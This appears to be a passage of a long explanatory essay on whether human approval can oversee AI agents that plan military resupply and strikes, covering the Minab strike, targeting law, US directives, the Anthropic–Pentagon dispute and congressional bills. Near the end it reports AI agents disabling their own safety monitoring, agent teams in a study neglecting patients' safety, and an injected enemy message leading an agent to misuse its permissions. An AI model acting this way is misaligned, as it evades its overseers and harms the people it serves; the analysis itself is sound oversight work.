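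Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds of review is probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels Israeli commanders chose to accept. If they are right, the speed of review mattered less than this earlier human decision. A commander who accepts weaker evidence gets a longer list with more innocent people on it, and reviewers then have more mistakes to find. Only records of how long reviewers took, what they looked at and how often they refused a target could settle the dispute, and the army has not published them.

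### Why the cases cannot give a catch rate

A single disaster can prove that a certain kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is, because outsiders are much more likely to hear about some approval decisions than others. They heard about Minab because many children died and satellite images had recorded the school's history. They may never hear about a missile that hits an empty warehouse by mistake, or a reviewer who removes a clinic from the target list. The Minab case is compatible with an error rate of 0.1% across the campaign's 13,000 strikes, which would mean 13 strikes hit the wrong target, or a rate of 1%, which would mean 130 did.

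There is also no comparison group, since nobody fought the same campaign without AI. Human approval failed before AI too. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said that its officials had used a faulty method to locate the intended target, their databases lacked the embassy's new address, and no stage of the review had caught the mistake. The reported causes in Minab are similar, which suggests that outdated data is an old weakness of targeting. The similarity doesn't show whether AI now makes this weakness rarer, or whether militaries fighting faster campaigns act on more outdated entries before anyone checks them.

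Researchers cannot tell which past strikes used AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the department was asked about civilian deaths from reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been involved. A military that doesn't record which tools contributed to a strike will have trouble learning from its mistakes.

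The Pentagon could publish some of the missing numbers without naming any targets or revealing much to an enemy. These include how many targets human reviewers refused during the 38 days, how many targets carried a warning about old intelligence, and how often commanders approved targets with that warning without a new check.

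## What do law and policy require of the human?

The law of armed conflict requires the people behind an attack to do much more than approve it. They must check that the target is military, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and choose the least harmful way of attacking that would still work. American policy also requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this rule applies to weapon systems, and planning software usually isn't a weapon system. In 2026 both houses of Congress considered extending the rules to AI that helps plan attacks.

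### What the law of armed conflict asks

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain and China are parties to it, and the United States accepts its core principles as binding customary law although it is not a party.

**Distinction** allows attacks only on military targets. Under Article 52 of the treaty, an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian building, such as a school, is in military use must presume that it is not. The Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. But the presumption helps only if somebody has a doubt. The Minab school was in the target database as a military building, so a reviewer who trusted the database had no reason to doubt its military use, unless a warning that the entry was old counts as a reason.

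**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate the harm, but the advantage depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, and the law provides no formula for weighing one against the other. An agent that labels a strike "proportionate" has therefore made a judgement that the commander is supposed to make.

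**Precautions** are the part of the law most relevant to approval. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Because the duty covers planners as well as deciders, a staff officer who runs an agent cannot leave all the checking to the commander.

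Suppose an agent proposes to strike a bridge at noon, with four expected civilian deaths, and the commander reasonably judges that four is not excessive for stopping a tank column. If a strike at 3 a.m. would stop the same column with one expected death, the law requires the commander to choose 3 a.m. where that is feasible. If the agent lists only daytime strikes, the commander can weigh each one correctly and still never consider this precaution, so option framing is a legal problem as well as a military one.

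Britain understands "feasible" to mean practicable in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. This definition sets no minimum review time. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile may have done everything feasible in twenty seconds, while a headquarters that spent weeks preparing a campaign would find it much harder to defend a twenty-second review.

Lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. This protects honest people from hindsight, but it can leave nobody responsible. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for having been given the wrong target. It also concluded that, because another agency had given senior leaders wrong information, it would be inappropriate to hold them criminally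 responsible.

The same committee wrote that commanders have a duty to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. In a headquarters that uses a planning agent, this duty plausibly includes making sure the approver can see how old the data is, because otherwise a poor display would make the approver's ignorance look reasonable.

Most of these rules concern attacks, so they hardly apply to the brigade's resupply agent. A convoy plan falls under the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. That duty would matter if the route ran through a crowded market, but it doesn't require anyone to check the load limit of a bridge.

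### Does Directive 3000.09 cover planning software?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them.

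The United States told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that "appropriate" in the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately flexible. It said the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the task, and that a person need not control the weapon by hand. This flexibility is sensible for a rule that covers both ship defences and long-range missiles, but it also makes the rule hard to break. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

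The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A planning agent whose plans wait for approval does neither without an operator. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon comes closer to covering such an agent, because it includes weapons that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them. It therefore covers target-ranking software inside a missile battery, but apparently not the same software in a headquarters planning tool with no weapon attached.

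The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow.

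The Pentagon last updated the directive in 2023, and that version was still current in June 2026. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that even the directive's central term is still disputed.

### The push to adopt AI faster

By contrast, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to turn the US military into an "AI-first" fighting force, as the legal publication Lawfare notes. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to treat slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release.

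This 30-day deadline is hard to reconcile with a safety case, which needs new tests for each new model. Software can complete a few hundred test runs in that time, but measuring whether officers catch the new model's mistakes takes far longer because people have to read the plans.

The strategy also set up a board that can waive internal requirements but not statutory ones. Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy, which is one reason it matters whether Congress writes its wording into law.

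In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). The order doesn't change the law of armed conflict or repeal the directive, but it gives officials reason to expect that their superiors will notice delays before they notice poor human review. A careful review that delays a new system by three months is easier to see than how often reviewers miss errors, which nobody has measured.

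Congress has already imposed some checks. The defence law for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. The law also gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare.

### Anthropic and limits set by contract

A supplier can also write limits into its contract. The January strategy directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts, which would prevent suppliers from setting limits stricter than the law. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using on classified networks, refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

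Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons without a person, and that the law has not kept up with what AI can do with data about citizens. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use AI in either way, but that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. After they failed to agree in late February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that label in court.

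The Pentagon has a point about accountability, because voters can remove a government but not a software company. Commanders also need to know that a tool will keep working during an operation. Anthropic's strongest argument is about reliability, because a manufacturer often knows better than its customer where its product fails. Companies routinely refuse to certify equipment for uses they have not tested.

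The dispute settled almost nothing about planning agents, though. Amodei listed operational planning among the uses that Anthropic supported, and Claude helped to generate and rank targets in Iran. A strike plan that an officer approves in ten seconds does not involve a fully autonomous weapon, so it would not have broken Anthropic's terms. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The wording OpenAI published bars using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, so it sets no higher standard for the quality of approval than that law and policy already set.

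Contracts are also hard to enforce on a classified network, where the supplier may not know what its model is doing, let alone how long an officer looked at the result. A contract could require the customer to share anonymous figures on refusals and review times, but neither side in the dispute was publicly asking for that.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee took up similar limits in June. Its draft would bar using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). These bans resemble Anthropic's two restrictions, though the first is looser because it depends on the word "appropriate".

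The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The House passed its own bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, and the House released its version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), so the bill had not become law by then. The details below come from the June drafts, which the negotiators were free to change.

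The Senate draft, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), begins with a policy of maximising the use of autonomy and AI while providing appropriate human oversight. It covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, so it probably reaches planning agents. As far as practicable, systems would have to:

- let operators supervise a weapon during a mission;
- let commanders or operators intervene or stop the use of force;
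- give operators enough information about the system's status and decision logic to understand and control it;
- keep records of target selection data, decision logic and what the operators did, so that others can review an engagement afterwards.

Much of this suits a drone better than a planning agent. Supervising a weapon in flight does not help if the plan gave it the wrong target. The duty to provide information is more useful, because it could require a planning tool to show where a target's details came from. The requirements for supervision and intervention also apply only "when appropriate given system design", which gives designers considerable discretion.

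The draft tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" with two levels. For weapons, Level 1 means little or no risk to life if the system fails, and Level 2 means moderate to high risk. The definitions describe levels of risk but do not specify how much human judgment each level requires.

Other AI capabilities are at Level 2 if they use legally protected personal data, or if their failure would severely affect the mission they were built for. A targeting agent would probably qualify on the second ground, since it can't do its job if it cannot plan. But the test does not include danger to civilians, even though the draft lists protecting them as one purpose of the levels. An agent that otherwise worked well but occasionally chose a school as a target might therefore seem to pose only a minor risk to its mission.

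Under other provisions, commanders and operators would take regular tests in identifying targets and assessing threats by hand, so that they could carry on if the software failed. They could also report an unreliable system or a poor display without fear of reprisal. Both measures would make an approver better able to refuse a plan.

The Arms Control Association describes two further measures, an incident repository to collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had separately proposed a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include it. An AI system could therefore help to choose the targets in a nuclear plan as long as a person made the launch decision. If a president had only minutes to choose from a short list of options, the choice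 of targets might matter almost as much as the launch decision.

The House draft is clearer about planning. It covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including those for operational planning and target development, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. It would have the Pentagon set requirements for approval, oversight and testing based on risk, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). Because the Pentagon would write those requirements, they could be strict or have little substance.

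The reach of two Senate bills depends on how they define their terms. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff, mentions AI that recommends "courses of action", but only as part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, so it might not cover a stand-alone planning tool. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly, defines "ultimate human responsibility" as an ability that a human has. A system can give an officer the ability to examine a plan even if the officer never uses it.

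Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that Congress's proposals for protecting civilians still have important gaps. Funding may be another gap. The Senate draft would rely on the Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Tests with real officers under realistic pressure are expensive, and with less money the office might be able to test only the software.

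### The UN talks, the Political Declaration, Britain and China

International talks have also focused mostly on weapons. Since 2017, a group of government experts has met in Geneva under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Its draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it describes systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. A planning agent that needs human approval falls outside that description, even if the human approves its plans carelessly.

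The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, applies far more broadly, to military AI in general, including decision support. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It calls for training so that people who use or approve the use of AI understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. Few official texts mention automation bias, which is the main way human approval fails. The declaration is not legally binding, and no inspectors check whether states follow it.

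Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising a system as it runs or setting its limits in advance. The Ministry of Defence's later directive on dependable AI applies across defence, so it covers a planning agent whether or not the agent is connected to a weapon. That makes it a better starting point for planning software than the American directive, under which people must first settle whether a database query is part of a weapon. The British directive also requires named people to answer for particular AI systems.

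China has told the UN talks that weapons must stay under human control. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover one with a working off switch. Few militaries would want a weapon they could not stop, so the ban would restrict China very little. It would not affect planning agents.

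The United States and China agree more closely about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Like the Senate draft, that commitment covers the final decision but does not address who or what prepares the options.

### Which rules would expose a rubber stamp?

Imagine an officer who approves 400 strike plans in a week, refuses none, and spends about twenty seconds on each. No disaster has happened yet. The rules differ in whether they apply to the planning software and in what might bring the officer's behaviour to light:

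| Rule | Does it cover a planning agent? | What might expose the officer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, for attacks | An investigation, most likely after visible harm |
| Directive 3000.09 | Apparently only as part of a weapon | Little, because the reviews examine the system before forces use it |
| Senate draft | Probably | Records of operators' actions, if somebody analyses them |
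| House draft | Yes, by name | Whatever requirements the Pentagon writes |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Nothing automatic, though better training might prevent the problem |
| British directive | Yes | A named official who looks for the pattern |
| Supplier's contract | Depends on its terms | Little, unless the military shares its records |

The law of armed conflict places the strongest demands on this officer, who must do everything feasible to verify each target. The officer has almost certainly not done that for 400 targets, but the law provides no routine check. Investigators usually arrive after an attack has gone wrong, and then they examine one approval out of hundreds.

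The record-keeping in the Senate draft could reveal the problem sooner. If the records include the times at which each plan was opened and approved, a simple query would find 400 approvals at twenty seconds each. But the draft calls for records good enough for review after an engagement. A plan the officer refuses leads to no engagement, so a headquarters might keep no record of it, and without the refusals reviewers can't tell whether an officer approves plans carefully.

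The incident repository has a similar problem. If a bad plan that an officer catches counts as a near miss, careful officers will file many reports, while officers who read nothing will file none. Anyone using the repository to compare headquarters could easily conclude that the most careless one was the safest.

Another part of the Senate draft would require the Pentagon to report how its staff use its general-purpose AI platform, including the average length of their prompts and how often they follow up after a first answer. The stated purpose is to learn whether staff use the tool in a sophisticated way. Congress could use the same kind of clause to require reports on how often approvers refuse a plan, how long they take, and how often they open the sources.

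Even those figures can mislead. An officer who knows they are being recorded can leave each plan open for ten minutes and refuse one in twenty at random. A test with planted errors is much harder to cheat, because the officer has to find the flaw. The draft's regular tests of manual skills are an obvious place to add such errors, though this would require a few more lines in the bill and many hours of officers' time.

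## Does human approval still work when the agent does more?

Human approval protects a headquarters best when the agent drafts one plan at a person's request. As the agent takes on more of the work, the approver sees a smaller share of the decisions behind each plan, and may end up approving only a goal. Suppose the brigade widens the role of its resupply agent in four stages:

| What the agent does | What the approver still sees | What the agent has already decided | Claim in the safety case that weakens |
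| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts one resupply plan on request | The whole plan and its sources | The route, the timetable and which alternatives to leave out | The approver catches most bad plans |
| Runs the staff process, from mission analysis to a draft order | A comparison of finished COAs | Which facts matter, how the enemy reacts and how to score the COAs | The approver's mistakes differ from the agent's |
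| Scans intelligence all day and proposes targets | The proposed targets | Where to look and what to pass over | Few of the agent's plans are bad |
| Directs other agents and vehicles towards a goal in plain language | The goal, the limits and later reports | The steps, who carries them out and when to ask a person | The agent cannot act without approval |

### From one plan to the whole staff process

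When the agent drafts a single plan, the supply officer has set the task and knows the brigade's roads, so he or she has a fair chance of noticing an odd route. The officer is most likely to miss a better plan that the agent left out.

An agent that runs the whole staff process also interprets the order from higher headquarters. If the order asks for the battalions to be resupplied by dawn if possible, the agent might record dawn as a fixed deadline. It would then drop every course of action that takes longer, including the safest, and the three that remain would look properly compared. A human staff briefs the commander on its mission analysis before it develops plans, which gives someone a chance to object. An agent that runs all the steps without a break removes that chance, unless the headquarters makes it pause after mission analysis.

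The approver also becomes less independent of the agent. An officer who helped to analyse the mission may remember the words "if possible", while one who knows the mission only from the agent's summary will read the plan with the agent's wrong deadline in mind. In the safety case's example, if the agent's wider role cut the share of bad plans with a visible flaw from seven in eight to one in two, the officer would catch 50% of bad plans instead of 80%, despite working just as carefully.

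In *Beyond Linear Planning*, two Finnish officers, Liikola and Blomvall (2025), argue that agents should help design operations as well as carry out predefined tasks. They think that human planners oversimplify war and cling to doctrine, and that teams of agents could propose options that a staff wouldn't usually consider. A commander facing a larger enemy would benefit from an original plan. But Liikola and Blomvall also want objectives to evolve while people and agents plan together, and an approver can't check a plan against an objective that the agent helped to rewrite. A headquarters could get most of the benefit by letting the agent suggest a new objective and having a person approve it separately before planning continues.

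AI models are quickly becoming able to complete longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows roughly tenfold a year.

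The 101st Airborne's brigade staff took about 23 hours to produce a complete order. A model with a time horizon that long could not necessarily replace them, because the 23 hours were the work of many people and a headquarters needs plans that succeed far more than half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can safely run unattended. Most of METR's tasks are in software, and agents do worse on messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one test that relied on judgement, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

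The trend in time horizons is more certain than the exact hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the spread between individual testers, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A brigade should therefore measure its agent on its own staff work before letting it do more.

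### When the agent looks for targets

Once the agent scans intelligence continuously, nobody has to ask it for a plan. It monitors drone video, intercepted messages and reports, and proposes targets such as enemy rocket launchers within range of the eastern road. Agent Network is meant to work roughly this way, with commanders deciding what to strike.

Approval is much harder when the agent also searches for targets. Suppose it examines 10,000 objects a day, of which 20 are launchers. It recognises 90% of the launchers and mistakes only 1% of the other objects for launchers. It will then propose 18 launchers and about 100 other objects, so about 85% of its proposals are wrong. An approver who catches 80% of the wrong proposals and refuses 10% of the correct ones would approve about 16 launchers and 20 other objects, so more than half of the approved targets would be wrong.

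With resupply plans, the same approver left a residual error of only 2.4%, because nine in ten of the agent's drafts were good. When the agent searches for targets, hardly anything it looks at is one, so false alarms outnumber real finds even when the false-alarm rate is low. The brigade could require confirmation from a second, independent source before the agent proposes a target. If that source confirmed every real launcher and only one in twenty of the false alarms, about 6% of the approved targets would be wrong, and the second source would do more for safety than the approver does.

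Reviewing 118 proposals at four minutes each takes nearly eight hours. The officer's power to refuse proposals also doesn't help with the two launchers the agent overlooked, because they never appear on the screen. A random sample of 300 from the almost 9,900 items the agent passed over would have only about a 6% chance of including either launcher. It would be better to feed the agent recordings of known launchers and count how many it reports.

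### When the agent directs others

The Pentagon wants software that lets people direct groups of uncrewed vehicles by describing what they want. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement of a $100 million prize for systems that people command "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The department is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

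The brigade commander might tell the agent to keep three battalions supplied until Friday. The agent breaks this into tasks. It sends a drone to look at the bridge, tells a scheduling agent to reserve trucks, and moves a group of uncrewed lorries forward. No person wrote these orders or approved them individually. If approving the goal counts as approving everything the agent does to reach it, the claim that the agent cannot act without approval is only nominally true. Even a drone that only watches can affect the operation, because an enemy who sees it circling the bridge can guess where the convoy will cross.

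A team of agents can also behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending.

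Each team had one manager and eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Testing a single agent is a poor guide to how a team will behave, and a team that does well on one task may do badly on another.

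The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none looks after the whole. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and when they found that it harmed patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for testing, finding and fixing, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker for the news recommender. Having the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. It worked best to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team and to also make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program.

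The study covered only Claude models and no military tasks, but a headquarters could easily divide work in the same way. If one agent chooses roads, another assigns trucks and a third schedules fuel, each may do its part well while none checks whether the weakest bridge can carry the heaviest truck. The brigade should test the agents together and make one agent and one officer responsible for the complete plan.

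### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that human judgement becomes ineffective when language-model agents combine battlefield data or manage a battle in lethal operations. She attributes this to four features that also make these agents useful: initiative, interpretation, goal-directedness and memory. She accepts that other agents may be compatible with human control.

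An agent with initiative decides what to examine next and when to consult a person. If trees hide a vehicle, it can send another sensor or settle for less certainty without asking anyone. It also interprets unclear evidence. If a commander says that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage, the agent might pick one because three cameras caught a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes. Being goal-directed, it splits a commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as events change, so it partly redefines what the commander wanted. Its memory also affects how it treats new information. It may rate a quiet area as dangerous because a similar radar pattern preceded an ambush, and an observer who doesn't know this can't tell whether the rating is sound.

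People want human judgement in the kill chain for various reasons, including safety, human dignity and having someone to hold responsible. Davidovic argues that human judgement serves none of these purposes unless it is a key part of the ordinary explanation for what happened. A missile hits one building and not another largely because of how someone selected and interpreted the intelligence. She concludes that a person's final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" if an agent did that work.

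Davidovic considers several objections. One is that developers and testers exercise human judgement before anyone uses the agent, which many policy proposals accept as a form of control. She replies that an agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans can depart so far from anyone's intentions that those intentions no longer explain the result. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it runs. She thinks it makes too many decisions for a person to follow, so a second AI system would have to monitor the agent and interpret its behaviour. She leaves open whether it would be enough for people to supervise that second system.

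The remaining objection is that a person still has the last word on each strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was near a murder scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out video evidence of an alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect, who is innocent. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the mistake happened mainly because of what the officer left out.

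The comparison fits an agent that searches for targets, because the approver never learns what the agent discarded. It also fits the published accounts of Minab, where the target database lacked an analyst's note that the building was a school. But people filtered the evidence in the prosecutor's case, and apparently in the Minab database too. The analogy shows that a final decision is weak when someone else has chosen the evidence, which was already true for commanders who relied on human staffs. An agent makes this worse mainly because nobody can hold it responsible for what it left out, so Davidovic's argument is stronger on responsibility than on safety.

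Safety depends partly on how often the approver changes the outcome, which a headquarters can measure. If an officer refuses 80 false targets out of 100, the officer's judgement is a key reason no missile hit those 80 places. Davidovic offers no such measurements, and her battlefield cases are largely hypothetical. She acknowledges that no public evidence shows that Lattice, the Anduril system in her main example, is built around a language-model agent.

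Davidovic also underrates how far engineers can restrict the four features. She writes that a language model would have to interpret even explicit rules in the software about when to consult a person. That is true of instructions to the model, but a timer that ends the run after an hour works however the model interprets its orders. A headquarters can also clear the agent's memory between missions. Her own recommendations include guardrails and control software that no language model interprets, so she evidently thinks some restrictions can work.

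She considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She wants governments to stop relying on human judgement as the main protection where it can't do much, and to develop better testing and oversight. That is good advice for an agent that proposes 118 targets a day. Her argument doesn't cover an agent that drafts resupply routes, and the officer who approves that agent's plans can still check most of what matters.

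### Can a commander approve only the intent?

Major Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, thinks commanders should treat agents as subordinates. His model in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) is mission command, the doctrine under which a commander says what to achieve and subordinates work out how. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* defines mission command strictly, with only the intent centralised and the subordinate deciding and acting as autonomously as possible. A brigade commander does not approve every turn a company commander makes, and couldn't if the radios failed.

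Nichols runs dozens of agents as a hobby, and they buy underpriced computer hardware according to his intent. He wants military commanders to set abort conditions, acceptable risk and escalation thresholds for agents in advance, as they already do for people. This is a serious alternative to approving every action, because an hour spent setting limits may protect people better than ten seconds spent on each of 360 actions. In Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano similarly propose replacing "episodic human intervention" with limits that apply continuously.

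Mission command depends on commanders knowing what their subordinates can do, though, and agents' abilities are much less predictable than people's. An officer who can plan a river crossing can also read a timetable. According to Nichols, METR's results show that Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He therefore wants the military to certify agents for particular tasks. This is sensible, but no one can certify an agent for situations that nobody has listed, and a commander's intent is useful because it covers those situations.

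Human subordinates also tend to make different mistakes from one another. Suppose that each of ten company commanders has a 5% chance of misreading an order, independently of the others. The chance that all ten misread it is about one in ten trillion. If ten copies of one model receive the same order, and each also has a 5% chance of misreading it, the chance that all ten do so could be close to 5%. The average number of misreadings is the same, but only the copies are likely to send the whole brigade the wrong way. Nichols recognises that identical agents can fail together, and suggests that finding one flaw would let engineers correct every copy, but this doesn't prevent failures that happen before anyone finds the flaw.

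Subordinates are also expected to refuse clearly unlawful orders. A June 2026 memorandum ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 so that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command", and Nichols argues that such respect requires the discretion to break a rule. Yet he removes suppliers' built-in refusals from his models because he thinks they protect the suppliers or reflect a foreign government's rules. For military use, he would let engineers train models on the law of war and have officials test them before release. Without that training and testing, removing refusals could produce a model that obeys any order.

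Nichols admits that responsibility does not pass down to an agent either. He holds the commander fully responsible, even for orders that agents write for other agents. This prevents people from using software as an excuse, but it could also turn the commander into a moral crumple zone, blamed for thousands of orders that no human could have read.

An agent may also interpret an order more broadly than the commander meant. In October, OpenAI reported that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

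Stating intent is therefore a good way to tell an agent what to achieve but a poor way to limit what it does. The brigade commander can let the agent work out how to supply the battalions if software outside the model confines it to certain roads, gives it no access to weapons and stops it at a set time. Approving only the intent is reasonable for actions that are easy to reverse, such as reserving a truck. Nobody can reverse a strike, so a person should still examine each target. Nichols would also "hold the line before kinetic force" in the first trials.

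### Counting the Pentagon's agents

Pentagon staff have built agents faster than anyone could examine them. By early May 2026, they had used a version of Google's Gemini to make more than 103,000 in under five weeks, DigitalToday reports, citing TechRadar. These agents run on an unclassified network, and the most popular draft paperwork such as after-action reports and staff documents. Staff ran each agent fewer than twice a week on average, about 180,000 runs in total, so many may have been experiments that their makers soon abandoned.

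The intelligence security official who described the enthusiasm for such agents to Defense One also doubted that the department could govern them all. Checking 20,000 new agents a week for an hour each would take 500 people working full time. But if the department's platform gives all these agents the same few permissions, one safety case can cover the whole group, and reviewers can concentrate on agents that need more permissions.

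An agent's role can still grow without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an officer builds an agent to summarise bridge reports, a colleague saves the summaries in a shared folder, and the brigade's planning agent starts reading them. The planning agent now depends on software that nobody tested for that purpose, but its permissions haven't changed, so nobody reopens its safety case. A log of which agents use one another's output would show the connection. Nichols wants the department to count agents as it counts other forces, and to record who has authority over them, which missions they are certified for, and how many further agents and orders they have created.

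### How to widen an agent's scope

A headquarters that wants its agent to do more should change only one of the six parts of the agent's scope at a time. If the brigade gives the agent a new intelligence feed and the power to reserve trucks in the same week, and the number of bad plans then doubles, nobody will know which change to reverse.

Each round of tests has to include the permissions the agent already has. An agent that reads messages from outside the brigade does limited harm if it can only save drafts, and an agent that reserves trucks is fairly safe if it reads only trusted records. An agent that can both read outside messages and reserve trucks might obey an instruction that an enemy planted in a message and reserve every truck for the wrong battalion. Six changes made one at a time need six rounds of tests, which is manageable, but six independent permissions have 64 possible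 combinations.

For the power to reserve trucks, the procedure might run:

1. The supply officer writes down the change, the claims in the safety case that it affects, and the results that would rule it out.
2. For a trial period, the agent proposes reservations but the software does not carry them out. Planners compare them with the reservations that the staff made.
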